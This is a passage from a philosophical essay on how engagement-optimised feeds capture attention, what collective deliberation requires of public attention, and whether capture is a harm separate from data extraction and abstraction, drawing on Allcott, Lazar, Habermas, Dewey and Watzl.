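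Finally, the students considered a plan under which all the participants at their university, themselves included, would switch off the app for four weeks. Now the average user was willing to pay $24 for this to happen with TikTok and $6 with Instagram. About 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app around.

Participants' answers had real money at stake, though the mass switch-off was less certain to happen than the individual one. An earlier account, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that the mass switch-off would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of that for Instagram at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

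Asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes. The payments suggest that users resent TikTok more than Instagram, and the survey suggests the reverse, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. Only 5 percent of respondents would have preferred a world without a maps app, included for comparison, which makes it unlikely that the students were just expressing a general dislike of phones.

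Users who wanted the app gone most commonly said they still used it for fear of missing out. This was the main motive for 40 percent of such users on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram, and addiction came up less often. Staying for this reason isn't capture as defined here, since a student who stays on Instagram because her friends arrange everything there may have thought about it carefully and decided correctly, given what her friends do. Bursztyn and colleagues have found a different way for engagement to diverge from what people want, one that also allows users to end up worse off overall, which the two-selves model rules out.

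### Attentional agency and how to measure it

When an app captures someone's attention, that person loses some attentional agency, meaning deliberate control over their attention. Lazar and colleagues argue that recommender systems predictably weaken this ability without destroying it. The systems learn mostly from pauses, clicks and other behaviour that takes little thought, and they offer few ways to correct them, which few people use. But having to make more choices doesn't necessarily give people more control. Lazar and colleagues also think that a purely chronological feed requires *too much* attentional agency, because readers must do all the sorting themselves.

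The simplest way to measure agency is to ask people how much of it they felt. In the questionnaire used in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), for example, people rate on a seven-point scale whether they felt they were "actively exploring rather than passively receiving". Researchers can compare these ratings across designs to help answer the question of cause that the time-limit experiment left open.

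*SwitchTube* (2026) compares three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos. One put search first, another put recommendations first, and the third let people switch between the two. Participants reported how much in control they felt when prompted during everyday use. They felt least in control with the recommendations version, where, as in YouTube's own mobile app, they could not turn recommendations off. The switchable version scored highest, but its lead over the search version fell just short of statistical significance. At least one participant also complained that search worked badly in the recommendations version, which may partly explain its low score.

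*A Necessary Evil* (2026), a paper about teenagers' privacy and safety settings, reports results from Twitter that support the same conclusion. Filters on the feed and a marker showing that the user had seen everything new improved people's sense of agency, but dashboards of time spent and prompts to close the app did not. Changing how the feed works seems to help more than prompting users to monitor or limit their use.

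Other researchers have catalogued the designs. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) draws on a review of 43 articles in which Monge Roffarello and colleagues identified eleven attention-capture patterns. Some are deceptive, such as fake social notifications. Others are seductive, such as "guilty pleasure" recommendations, which tempt people with short-term satisfaction. Such a catalogue helps identify designs that may capture attention, but the same pattern can affect people differently. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* notes that some users say notifications make them check an app less, because they know it will alert them when something they want arrives.

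People can also feel in control when they aren't, so *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on that feeling. It defines "pull" as the value a platform delivers to a user, divided by the most it could deliver given its technology and what it knows about that user. If the best possible feed would be worth 10 to her and the actual feed is worth 7, pull is 0.7. "Push" is the matching fraction for people who want to show her something, such as advertisers and influencers. When the two sides want exactly opposite things, push and pull add up to 1.

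Platforms already estimate such values when they rank content, so they could calculate pull without collecting new data. But they estimate them from behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure inherits the weaknesses of revealed preference. A platform that mistook moreishness for value could get a perfect score while showing 14 items to somebody who wanted 10.

### Objections

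The participants in the time-limit experiment revealed two conflicting preferences, and their behaviour alone can't settle which one to respect. Some economists would reject the idea of a hidden reflective choice because they think people's actions show what they want. On this view, a man who says he wants to watch less but keeps watching has shown that his desire to watch is stronger. But setting a time limit and giving up money to keep it are also actions, so they reveal a preference too.

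The objector can also ask why the person who sets the limit should win, since she may undervalue fun when she isn't having any. Kleinberg and colleagues simply stipulate that the far-sighted self is the one that counts. The experiment offers some support for taking her side. Every day for twelve weeks, people could loosen their limits for the next day, knowing what they had been missing, and most kept them. They also reported afterwards that their actual screen time was closer to their ideal, so their later judgement agreed with the one they had made when setting the limits, and only their judgement in the moment differed.

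Reports of regret can also be unreliable. People may say they waste time on their phones because it sounds respectable, and participants in an experiment may set limits to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues answer that a wish to please researchers might explain a single decision but is unlikely to explain twelve weeks of keeping to limits. They also estimated self-control problems separately, from how participants valued payments for cutting down, and got an even larger result. About a quarter of participants said they valued those payments partly as an incentive to use their phones less. The evidence still depends partly on self-reports, since the surveys encouraged people to match their limits to their stated ideal. The ratings in the Twitter audit are more open to this objection because they rest entirely on what the raters said.

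Capture doesn't depend on feeds being new. A thriller that keeps someone reading until two in the morning can be a case of it, and so can a television series. Critics once said much the same about novels, and later about television, and society survived both. That is a good reason to be wary of predictions of ruin, but a weaker reason to doubt that capture occurs. The amount of capture may also have changed. When Allcott and colleagues asked people which activities they did too much or too little, smartphones and social media were both in the top five, alongside exercise, retirement saving and unhealthy food. Television ranked lower. A plausible reason for the difference is that a feed adjusts to each reader by the minute, while a novelist writes one ending for everybody.

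Paternalism is the most serious worry, because a critic can use "what you would choose on reflection" to overrule almost anyone. A regulator who dislikes dance videos can decide that nobody would watch them on reflection. Taking the standard from users, and looking for evidence of it in choices they actually make, protects against this. Allcott and colleagues do this for particular features. They call a feature addictive if users choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes users want to allow themselves more time. By that test, a dance video that people look forward to would not count as addictive.

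Browne and Watzl (2025), in *The attention market—and what is wrong with it*, go further, arguing that the usual liberal defence of free markets doesn't cover markets in attention. These markets sell influence over a capacity that shapes how people act and form beliefs, so they threaten the autonomy that liberals want markets to respect. That would justify some suspicion of the trade as a whole, but not treating all users alike. A compulsory limit of an hour a day would help some of the 13 percent who lose more than 100 minutes to poor self-control, but it would also take time from people who are happy with how they spend it. Optional limits and recommendations that users can switch off largely avoid this problem.

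Children are the hard case. Adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, as Allcott and colleagues point out, and may have little wish to limit it. There may be no definite answer to what a ten-year-old would choose on reflection, so the case for protecting her is openly paternalistic and has to rest on what adults judge to be in her interests.

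## What collective deliberation needs from attention

The argument's third claim is that collective deliberation depends on the attention of ordinary people. Captured attention is a loss to the public only if this claim is true. Testing it means working out how much attention deliberation needs, and what kind.

### Three requirements

Collective deliberation requires enough people to give some attention to public matters, to consider the same questions at roughly the same time, and to do so in a way that lets them weigh reasons. We can call these requirements amount, overlap and quality. A public can fail any one of them while meeting the other two.

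Suppose the council that wants to close the high street to cars invites comments for six weeks and receives only four. Most shopkeepers learn of the plan when workmen arrive with bollards. The plan got too little attention, which is an old problem. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American philosopher John Dewey complained that city voters took an intense interest in trams or food markets for a while and then forgot about them. He blamed the complexity of the issues, but also the cinema, the radio, cheap reading matter and the motor car. He wrote that people in most circles yawned at political topics and then talked eagerly about makes of car.

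People's attention can fail to overlap even when there is plenty of it. Suppose 1,000 residents each follow one local issue a month, and the council acts only when at least 300 people press it on the same issue. If the residents divide evenly among ten issues, each issue has 100 followers and the council can ignore all ten. With the same total attention, the residents could all follow the same issue and switch to a new one each month, and the council would have to deal with all ten issues in ten months.

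People also need to know that others are attending. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, describes collective attention as many people attending to the same thing, each aware that the others are too. Three hundred shopkeepers who each worry privately about the bollards don't have it, because each may think the others are content. Readers in early eighteenth-century London had collective attention. According to Jürgen Habermas, in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, people discussed journals such as Defoe's *Review* and Swift's *Examiner* in clubs and coffee houses, at home and in the streets.

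Attention is poor in quality if the whole town watches the same twenty-second clip of shouting on the same evening and everyone forms a view about who was rude. It is also poor if people hear only one side's reasons, because they then cannot weigh them against others. Habermas gives a graver example of this second kind in his 2006 lecture *Political Communication in Media Society*. Americans gave a great deal of shared attention to the case for invading Iraq in 2003, but Habermas was struck that the White House's account met no serious rival interpretation, which he thought a responsible press should have supplied.

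Weighing reasons doesn't require politeness or agreement. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) denies that democratic debate should resemble a friendly university seminar. People who think they are right will argue harder, and they learn from each other only if they are free to say no.

### How a public comes to recognise itself

Dewey explains why a public needs attention to exist. He starts from the consequences of actions. A conversation is private if it affects only the two people having it, but if it affects many others, as when merchants plan to monopolise a market, those others have a common interest in controlling it. He defines a public as everyone affected so much by such indirect consequences that someone needs to look after their interests systematically.

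His example is the blood feud. An injured man once settled matters privately with his attacker. But both men called on friends and relatives, and the quarrel could involve whole families for generations. Once people recognised this wider harm, they set up rules for compensation and appointed officials to apply them.

Recognition is the difficult part, because people can suffer from something without knowing its cause, and then they don't know whom to join or what to demand. Dewey describes American farmers who expanded and took on mortgages during the First World War, when demand was high and politicians urged them to grow more. After the war, impoverished countries could no longer buy the food, and prices fell. The farmers felt the results sharply but could hardly have foreseen them. Dewey thought modern industry had produced many such groups, too scattered and changeable to recognise themselves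 as publics. Better communication would help, but he believed it had to end in face-to-face talk among neighbours.

Lazar adapts this account in two main ways. He thinks the exercise of power, more than harmful side effects, makes a public necessary. He also thinks people need a public wherever someone has significant power over them, including in universities and across national borders. His example of success is the public that formed in response to the big technology companies, partly on those companies' own platforms, and contributed to new regulation in the European Union.

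A public sphere is the environment in which people communicate publicly. Lazar calls it "civically robust" to the extent that it helps effective publics form in response to power. Forming such a public requires reliable information that nearly everyone has and knows that others have, as well as some protected private space in which to form ideas. Its members must be able to find one another, which depends on collective attention. They must also tolerate one another enough to talk and trust one another enough to accept a decision that may go against them.

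Lazar's version of the quality requirement requires only that people listen to opponents and treat them as having a say. He deliberately leaves out any rule that people should argue from the common good, because he says such rules favour people who are already privileged and clever with words. Even his limited requirement rules out much of what gets attention online. When Twitter's users all turned on one person for a day, they were paying collective attention to their target but hardly listening.

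### Not everyone has to deliberate

A country of fifty million people cannot hold one conversation, so Habermas divides the work of deliberation among different parts of a political system. At the centre, parliaments, courts and government agencies argue under formal rules and make binding decisions. Around them, in the public sphere, journalists, politicians, lobbyists and campaigners put issues before large audiences. Everyday talk among citizens feeds into the public sphere and responds to it.

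The system as a whole has to gather the relevant issues and information, test them with arguments for and against, and lead people to say yes or no for good reasons. Habermas expects the public sphere mainly to do the gathering, which prepares the agenda for political institutions. A family row about parking or a shallow news bulletin can be useful even without good reasoning, as long as other parts of the system test what it raises.

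On this view, a typical citizen needs only fairly little attention, enough to notice a problem, hear the main positions and choose between them at an election. Others can do much of the careful weighing. Overlap in what citizens attend to is harder to delegate, because a committee can study delivery bays for busy residents but cannot learn from that study which problems the residents have in common. So it makes sense that Habermas gives the public sphere the task of directing all citizens' attention to the same topics, and says that democracy as a whole suffers when it can no longer do so.

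He suspects that heavy users of social media are coming to see the public sphere as just one circle of like-minded people among many, but admits that the data to test this hypothesis are lacking.

The division of labour also requires that the media be independent of the government and of powerful businesses, and that citizens can answer back. Habermas cites Silvio Berlusconi, who used his television and press holdings to promote himself and, once in government, to support laws that served his interests. His channels also moved Italian television from political education towards films, quiz shows and football.

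### Why people look away

Shared attention resembles a public good, such as clean air. Everyone, including people who never read the news, benefits from living among people who notice common problems, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Lazar describes civic robustness as a public good in this sense. Attention itself is rivalrous, because attention given to one thing can't be given to another. Each person therefore bears the full burden of their own attention to common problems but receives a tiny share of the benefit.

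Suppose a town council is about to sign a bad contract that will cost each of the town's 1,000 households £200. Following the matter takes an evening, which each household could instead spend on something it values at £20. Each household that follows it raises the chance of stopping the contract by a tenth of a percentage point, so if all 1,000 do, the contract is certain to fail.

A household that follows the matter gains 0.001 × £200, or 20p, for itself, and the town as a whole gains £200. Following it takes an evening worth £20, so the household is £19.80 better off looking away, whatever the others do. But if every household looks away, each loses £200, which they could have avoided by each giving up an evening worth £20.

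Now suppose that each of the first 50 households to follow the matter raises the chance of stopping the contract by 2 percentage points, and that any further households add nothing. The town can now save £200,000 if 50 households each give up an evening worth £20, at a total cost of £1,000. But each of those households can expect to gain only £4 (0.02 × £200) from giving up its evening. Dividing the labour greatly reduces the total cost of public attention, but it doesn't give an ordinary household a reason to supply it.

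Some people do have a reason to keep watch, because anyone with more than £1,000 at stake, such as a rival contractor, will gain more than £20 on average. The town may therefore get some watchers, but their interests will be unusual, and they may not object to a contract that is bad for everyone else. If a better video app raises the value of an evening at home from £20 to £30, the stake needed to make watching worthwhile rises from £1,000 to £1,500, and some of these watchers drop out too. This happens even if the app is simply more enjoyable.

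The example exaggerates how much people look away, because real people are less calculating. Some enjoy politics, some feel a duty to follow it, and journalists are paid to. Habermas points out that citizens keep voting although political scientists tell them how little one vote matters, because voting is something they do together on the assumption that every vote counts. But the example still explains why a public might give politics too little attention even when each person is content with how they use their own.

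It also explains why better personalisation may not help. A resident can click on a video she likes, but, as Lazar and colleagues observe, she cannot use a click to tell a platform that she would like to live in a country where people deliberate well. A feed could perfectly match how she would, on reflection, want to spend her evening and still leave nobody in the town watching the council.

Lazar illustrates how small acts add up with a grimmer case. A man will drown if the water in his tank exceeds 700 litres, and each of 1,000 people can press a button that adds one litre and earns them a reward. If they all press, he drowns, although no single litre made the difference. Lazar applies this to online abuse, where thousands of harmless-looking likes can amount to mass contempt. He concludes that punishing individuals would be disproportionate, and that the platform should act because it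 brings their contributions together. A similar conclusion seems right for inattention, since it would be absurd to blame one tired parent for the state of public debate.

Overlap involves a different incentive. When everyone at work is talking about the high street, a resident has a selfish reason to read about it, because she can then join in. Shared attention can sustain itself in this way. But if her colleagues each follow something different, no one gains by being the first to return to local news.

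### Did mass publics ever deliberate?

Critics have doubted for at least a century that ordinary citizens can understand public affairs well enough to direct them. The journalist Walter Lippmann made this argument in *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public*, and Dewey was largely answering him. Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis. By his account, only about half of eligible Americans still voted in the 1920s, and many of those voted against something rather than for anything. Habermas likewise concedes that studies of turnout and public ignorance were already discouraging before digital media.

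Habermas's lecture offers two replies. The first is that people can reach sensible political views without remembering many facts, by building up impressions from bits of news they have since forgotten. The second is that ordinary people reason well when they have the chance. Habermas cites an experiment by the political scientist Michael Neblo, who asked people for their opinions on issues such as affirmative action, had them debate these in groups five weeks later, and asked again after another five weeks. Opinions moved in one direction instead of polarising, and participants were better informed. Habermas admits that results from small groups are limited evidence about a whole nation. The participants also had a set time and subject, which the wider public lacks.

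So the sceptics are right that there was no golden age. The third claim can still be true, because it requires only that publics deliberate better with more attention than with less. But if most people in 1990 were barely following public affairs, feeds cannot have reduced their deliberation by much.

### Is an attentive minority enough?

The system described above already allows for specialists, and some critics would leave nearly everything to them. Dewey agreed that experts should carry out the investigations. He thought the public needed only to be able to judge how the experts' findings bore on common concerns. But he argued that experts who never hear from the public about its needs will end up governing in the interests of a few.

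Who follows public affairs therefore matters, as well as how many people do. Interest in public affairs rises with social status, and Habermas describes a cycle that can result. Poorer citizens see no improvement in their lives and stop voting, parties then neglect them because they don't vote, and they have even less reason to take part. A whole class of people can be badly harmed by its members' inattention, even though each member's own inattention does that person almost no harm.

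A small attentive minority could be enough for collective deliberation if it resembled everyone else and the rest of the public could step in when it went wrong. But such a minority is rarely representative by default, and the rest of the public can step in only if they have some attention to spare, though perhaps only occasionally.

### Does a shared agenda silence minorities?

If everyone discusses the same questions, somebody has to choose them, and the choice will usually suit the majority. Nancy Fraser made this a central criticism of Habermas in 1990, arguing that subordinate groups do better with publics of their own. Lazar thinks social media has helped here. Broadcasters made programmes for the median viewer, but online platforms have let people from marginalised groups find one another and work out what they have in common.

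This is a serious problem for anyone who treats overlap as good in itself. Part of the overlap in the age of three television channels existed because the channels left things out, so some of its decline may be an improvement. But small publics usually want something from the large one, such as a change in the law, and to get it they need its attention at some point. Habermas suggests that publics formed around single issues do little harm if their memberships overlap, because the same people then carry concerns from one to another. On this view, many separate conversations can meet the overlap requirement, as long as an issue can pass from a small group to the whole public while there is still time to act on it.

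### Publics as lasting groups

Some political scientists who study organising think that theories of deliberation start from a mistaken idea of the public. They mainly criticise the enthusiasm, especially among people who build AI systems, for citizens' assemblies, whose members reason together and then disband. They say that people mostly enter politics as members of groups, with interests they don't intend to set aside. Groups that last, such as parties, unions and churches, teach their members to bargain and accept defeat, because everyone expects to meet again.

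Their chief example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, 46 Muslim centres and organisations, and about 500 child-care centres. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while Muslim members and some rural members supported the ruling. The coalition stayed together, and the following year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. The coalition's former director, Doran Schrantz, credits years of practice, in which organisers from the different groups met for four hours every other Monday and their leaders for three hours a month.

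This case changes the quality requirement. Members of ISAIAH had to weigh one another's reasons and also keep track of one another's interests and promises for years, which takes far more attention than reading about an issue before a vote. If publics work this way, a feed could do damage by keeping people from meetings even while it improved their knowledge of the news. Researchers would then need to look at membership and attendance as well as what people read and watch.

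However, one successful coalition does not prove that lasting groups are enough. Germany between the wars had many clubs and associations, and some of them helped the Nazis gain power. Even when members of a group pay close attention to one another, they still need some willingness to listen to people outside it.

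## Whether capture is a harm apart from abstraction and extraction

If a public needs its members' attention, it suffers when feeds capture too much of it. The fourth step of the argument holds that neither extraction nor abstraction fully covers this loss. Some critics of digital technology would call it extraction, because feeds take something from people. Others would call it abstraction, because feeds treat people as bundles of clicks and miss what they care about.

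Whether capture is a separate harm matters because it affects the choice of remedy. People who complain of extraction usually ask for consent and payment, while those who complain of abstraction usually ask to have people represented more accurately. If capture is a form of either harm, the matching remedy should cure it. If it is a separate harm, a company could pay its users properly and understand them perfectly, yet still wrong them by capturing their attention.

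### Harms of abstraction

Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), in *Abstracted Away*, define abstraction as omitting unnecessary details and emphasising important ones, to model something for a stated goal. For example, a programming student who writes a function that calls another function learns to ignore what happens inside the second one. Deciding which details are unnecessary is a judgement about what matters, even when it looks like simplification.

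*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) is the best-known warning about abstraction in machine learning. It describes five "traps", one of which is to treat the software as the whole system and leave out the people who use it. For example, a risk score for criminal defendants can pass a statistical test of fairness while judges follow it for some defendants and ignore it for others.

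Raman and colleagues describe an introductory data science course from their own training, in which students modelled insurance risk from medical records. In one step, students had to delete people whose data lay too far from the norm, and the three authors realised that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. The assignment included a discussion question about the people removed, then continued without them. Raman and colleagues call an abstraction "ungrounded" when it strips out details so important that it fails at its goal or puts people at risk.

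Most abstraction is useful, but it becomes a harm when somebody suffers because of what it left out. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) point out that a price lets people trade without understanding how the goods were made. They also argue that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where the 2008 crisis was building up.

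### Harms of extraction

Writers on extraction take their main metaphor from mining. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), argues that companies collect more data about behaviour than they need to run their services, and turn the surplus into predictions they can sell. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), compare this to the colonial seizure of land. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) extends the criticism to the mines that supply lithium for batteries and to the low-paid workers who label data.

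In each case, someone takes something of value without fair consent or fair return. The return can be unfair even when both sides need each other. Farrell and colleagues describe a lasting tension between people who produce information and those who distribute it, because distributors profit from getting it cheaply. They worry that the few owners of large AI models can keep most of the gains.

Some writers count attention among the things companies take from people. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who says companies' duty to maximise shareholder value leads them to exploit every human resource, and names attention alongside thoughts, relationships, labour and the environment. Newman (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, writes of "attention capitalism" and attributes 75 percent of Google's revenue to attention sales.

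### Cases that separate the three

Suppose a charity makes nature films and shows them through a feed that runs entirely on the viewer's phone. The feed picks each film according to how long she watched the last few, and deletes everything when she closes it. The charity sells no advertising, collects no data and asks for no donations. The viewer meant to watch for an hour and, on reflection, would have stopped there, but one film runs into the next and she watches for five. The charity has captured four hours of her time without extracting anything, at least in the ordinary sense, because it has nothing afterwards that it didn't have before.

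A welfare office scores applicants for need using a formula that adds up the income of everyone at an address. A woman who rents a room from a well-paid stranger therefore looks comfortable, and the office turns her down. Her complaint is that the formula misdescribes her. She gave her details willingly, nobody profits from them, and the form took ten minutes.

A company can copy a novelist's books to train a language model, and pay her nothing, without ever holding her attention. Farrell and colleagues describe such models as lossy summaries of their training data, so some abstraction occurs. But her complaint doesn't depend on it, because she would have at least as good a case if the model could reproduce every sentence exactly.

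The last case is a video app with an excellent model of its user. The model correctly predicts that she wants to be asleep by eleven, that she will stay until half past twelve if the next video starts by itself, and that she will regret it in the morning. The app starts the next video, and the company has thus used its understanding of her to override her plans.

Someone could accept all four cases and still maintain that capture is always either abstraction or extraction. The charity's feed measures viewers by watch time alone, so its capture might be abstraction, and the video app presumably sells advertising, so its capture might be extraction. But suppose the charity's feed asks each viewer when she wants to stop, and correctly predicts which film she won't be able to leave. The charity thinks people ought to know more about eels, so at eleven o'clock the feed plays the film about eels.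 The charity takes nothing from her and misunderstands nothing about her, but it has still captured her attention.

Capture, abstraction and extraction usually occur together in commercial products. González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) come close to covering all three in *Attention is all they need*. They describe a cycle in which people use a platform, the company extracts data from their activity, and its designers and algorithms use that data to tune the platform so that people return. They also argue that this process breaks a person up into a collection of behavioural patterns for software to manage, which sounds much like a harm of abstraction. It may therefore take an invented charity to separate the three. Harms that occur together can still be distinct, just as a court can convict someone of fraud and acquit them of forgery even though the two crimes often occur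 together.

### Is capture a kind of extraction?

A defender of the extraction view can reply that the charity did take something, namely the viewers' attention. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Attention is a resource, because people have a limited amount of it and it is worth something.
2. Anyone who holds another person's attention takes some of that resource.
3. Capture takes it without fair consent, because capture bypasses or overrides the person's reflective choice.
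4. Taking a resource without fair consent or return is extraction.

Capture is therefore extraction, and many critics write as if they accept this. Michel and Gandon, for example, call mental time "a new oil" and describe users as the producers in the attention market.

González de la Torre and colleagues doubt the first premise. They trace the idea that attention is a limited resource to the 1950s, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent treated the nervous system as a single channel of limited capacity. Researchers have since looked for the upper limit in the laboratory without finding it. They have found that some tasks interfere with one another, often for bodily reasons, as when someone tries to play the guitar and light a cigarette at the same time. On this view, people select what to attend to in order to act coherently, and the idea of a scarce supply explains little.

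This criticism weakens the comparison with oil, but the extraction argument can still hold. A resident who is watching clips can't also follow the council meeting, whether because attention is scarce or because the two tasks interfere with each other, and her evenings are limited.

The second premise is more doubtful. A company that mines copper ends up with copper, but when the charity holds a viewer for four extra hours, nobody gains four hours. If a prankster traps a man in a lift for an hour, the man loses the hour and the prankster has wronged him, but the wrong is confinement, which the law treats separately from theft.

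An advertising platform gains from its users' attention, but Browne and Watzl argue in *The attention market* that attention markets trade in the ability to *influence* attention. They compare this, with reservations, to the labour market, where employers buy a say in what workers do. Influence over someone's attention can be valuable to a buyer even though the attention itself is never transferred.

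The defender could instead count any loss that one person imposes on another without consent as taking. The prankster would then be extracting something, and so would a neighbour whose dog barks all night. Capture would count as extraction, but only because "extraction" had come to mean little more than imposing a loss.

Imagining that users are paid in full helps to test the argument. Suppose the woman who regrets spending half an hour a night on a video app, because one clip runs into the next, would sell half an hour of her evening for £5. If the company offers her the money in advance and she accepts after thinking it over, it has neither captured her attention nor extracted anything. If the app instead carries on as before and £5 arrives in her account the next morning, she has had a fair return, but the app still kept her watching after she wanted to go to bed.

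The defender can answer that the second version is still extraction, because the user never consented. But she did consent to the terms of service, the data collection and even the general idea of videos that start by themselves, though not to the app overriding her wish to stop. The defender therefore needs the idea of capture to explain why the exchange was unfair, which suggests that the wrong of capture is more basic than the wrong of extraction.

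The essay *If Your Attention Isn't a Resource, What Is It?* accepts that extraction describes the commercial facts well enough, as does a newer comparison with fracking, in which high-pressure content brings the viewer's data to the surface. But it finds this picture incomplete. Watzl offers another in *The Ethics of Attention*. He asks the reader to imagine knowing everything about what a woman attends to and nothing about what she believes, wants or feels. The reader could still work out a good deal about her character and what she cares about.

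Watzl explains this by treating attention as an activity: a person is always setting priorities among the parts of her mental life. Her surroundings influence those priorities to varying degrees, and she also guides them herself. A feed that makes the next clip harder to ignore interferes with this activity. On this account, the complaint against the feed is more like the man's complaint about the lift than a complaint about theft.

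Bartek Chomanski takes a similar approach to rights. As Fortney (2025) explains, Chomanski argues that attention is an especially central mental capacity, so rights to attention protect people's pursuit of their fundamental interests. Such rights could forbid interference even when nobody gains from it.

Watzl acknowledges that his theory of attention is open to dispute, because many psychologists think the word covers several loosely related processes. But the reply to the extraction argument is compatible with their view, since it requires only that people can direct their attention and that someone can interfere with this without acquiring anything.

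### Is capture a kind of abstraction?

The other reduction starts from the numbers that feeds use:

1. An engagement-optimised system treats a person through measured behaviour, such as watch time.
2. Measured behaviour is a crude stand-in for what she would choose on reflection.
3. The system holds her for longer than she would choose because it acts on the stand-in.
4. Harm that comes from acting on a representation that leaves out what matters is a harm of abstraction.

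On this view, capture happens because platforms misunderstand people. The model of the impulsive and reflective selves fits this view, because the platform in that model means well but misreads its users. If real companies are like that platform, the abstraction argument is right about the cause of the problem.

Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, quote Sean Parker, an early Facebook executive, who said in 2017 that the company had been "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology" and that its founders understood this and did it anyway.

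Castro and Pham also describe the method Nir Eyal sets out in *Hooked*, his design manual for apps. The designer first triggers a visit, perhaps with a notification, and then prompts a simple action such as checking messages. The action brings a reward that varies unpredictably, from many likes to another picture of an acquaintance's cat. Finally, the user adds something to the product, such as a photo, which makes a return visit more likely. Eyal compares the variable reward to a slot machine's. A slot machine can keep people playing when they want to leave, and its designer can know that they want to leave.

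Parker was speaking with hindsight and may have exaggerated how deliberate the design was. But the abstraction argument requires that capture always come from a poor representation, so it fails if even a few designers knew what they were doing. It is also hard to apply to a thriller that keeps someone reading until two in the morning, since the novelist has no representation of that particular reader.

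We can test this argument by supposing a perfect metric, just as we used payment to test the other. In the earlier figures for the two-selves model, a feed with no moreish content holds a user for 10 items and gives her 10 units of welfare, while a very moreish feed holds her for 19 items and gives her 1. Suppose the company earns a penny per item from advertising. With a perfect metric, it would know that earning the extra 9p lowers her welfare by 9 units, but it could still choose to do so. More accurate data could even help it work out exactly how moreish it can make the feed before she stays away altogether.

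If the company made the metric its goal, capture would disappear, because a system that always does what people would choose on reflection cannot override that choice. But the cure would then depend on the company's aims as well as its accuracy. The defender might still call this abstraction, because the company's goal leaves out what matters even if its model doesn't. But a burglar's plans also leave out the householder's interests, and nobody thinks burglary is wrong because it misdescribes people.

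A perfect metric may also be impossible. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish uncertainty about a standard, which a system can reduce by learning, from cases where no standard exists until people work one out. A system could learn a resident's preferred bedtime, but how much of her evening she should give to the town's affairs may have no settled answer until she has argued about it with her neighbours. Dobbe and colleagues also value dissent as feedback because it lies outside the pattern of earlier inputs. A metric built from past choices will tend to miss an objection that nobody has yet raised.

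The conclusion that capture *can* occur without abstraction or extraction is conceptual. It depends on the definitions and on whether the invented cases make sense, so it would hold even if every real platform did all three at once. Someone could avoid it by defining abstraction or extraction much more broadly, but the harm they redefined would then be less distinctive.

Companies may capture attention because they misread what people want or because they profit from people's time. How much each contributes is an empirical question, and the answer determines which remedies would work. Better surveys and controls could prevent most capture, with little loss to anyone, if misreading is the main cause. But if profit is the main cause, companies already have a reason to ignore the survey results.

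### What philosophers object to

Philosophers who criticise the attention economy often find several wrongs in it. Castro and Pham use a framework by the philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market noxious when it is toxic to important human values. The framework has four tests:

- whether the market does extreme harm to individuals;
- whether it harms society, for example by damaging institutions that democracy needs;
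- whether people take part with weakened agency, as young children and addicts do;
- whether it exploits urgent needs that leave people unable to bargain.

A bad enough result on any one of the four tests can be sufficient, and Castro and Pham think the attention economy does badly on all of them. Capture belongs mainly under the test for weakened agency. The test for urgent needs is closer to extraction. Castro and Pham argue that many people must accept the platforms' terms because their work and their friends' weddings are organised there. Even a user who fully understood an app's design could be in this position.

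Castro and Pham's evidence of harm to individuals is the weakest part of their case. Much of it is correlations between teenagers' use of new media and their unhappiness, plus a few trials, including one in which people gave up Facebook for a week. They also cite a study in which older adults who used social media often reported less loneliness. Their conclusion that the market's noxiousness is "no longer plausibly in doubt" goes too far. But the four tests are separate, so doubts about teenagers' mental health don't weaken the points about agency and bargaining.

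Objecting to the sale of attention in itself seems too strong. A woman who accepts £40 to watch advertisements in a focus group for an hour has sold some of her attention, and it is hard to see who has wronged her.

Bhargava and Velasquez base their case mainly on exploitation. As González de la Torre and colleagues summarise it, they argue that platforms exploit cognitive vulnerabilities, and that people find it hard to escape because the internet is everywhere. They classify the resulting harms using Martha Nussbaum's account of the capabilities that a life with dignity requires. The arrangement also insults the user, because she supplies the data that make the platform harder for her to leave.

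Exploitation connects the other complaints because it concerns how a company gets what it extracts. Capture may be the means, but exploitation also requires someone to use another person's weakness for their own ends. An engineer who accidentally made a feed harder to stop using would capture people's attention without exploiting anyone. An argument based on addiction also applies less well to people who lose an evening only now and then.

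James Williams, a former Google strategist turned philosopher, has called the liberation of attention the "defining moral and political struggle of our time" (quoted in Watzl). In *Stand Out of Our Light* (2018), he uses "attention" broadly to include the "spotlight" that lets people do what they want to do, the "starlight" that lets them become who they want to be, and the "daylight" that lets them work out what to want.

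The idea of daylight strengthens the earlier doubt about people whose tastes an app has shaped. If years of use have damaged someone's ability to reflect, asking what she would choose on reflection may not reveal the damage. Williams's wider notion allows for this possibility but is much harder to test.

Schuster and Lazar, in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, raise the more specific worry that recommender systems interfere with people's attention to morally relevant factors. A person who overlooks such a factor may treat somebody badly without losing anything herself.

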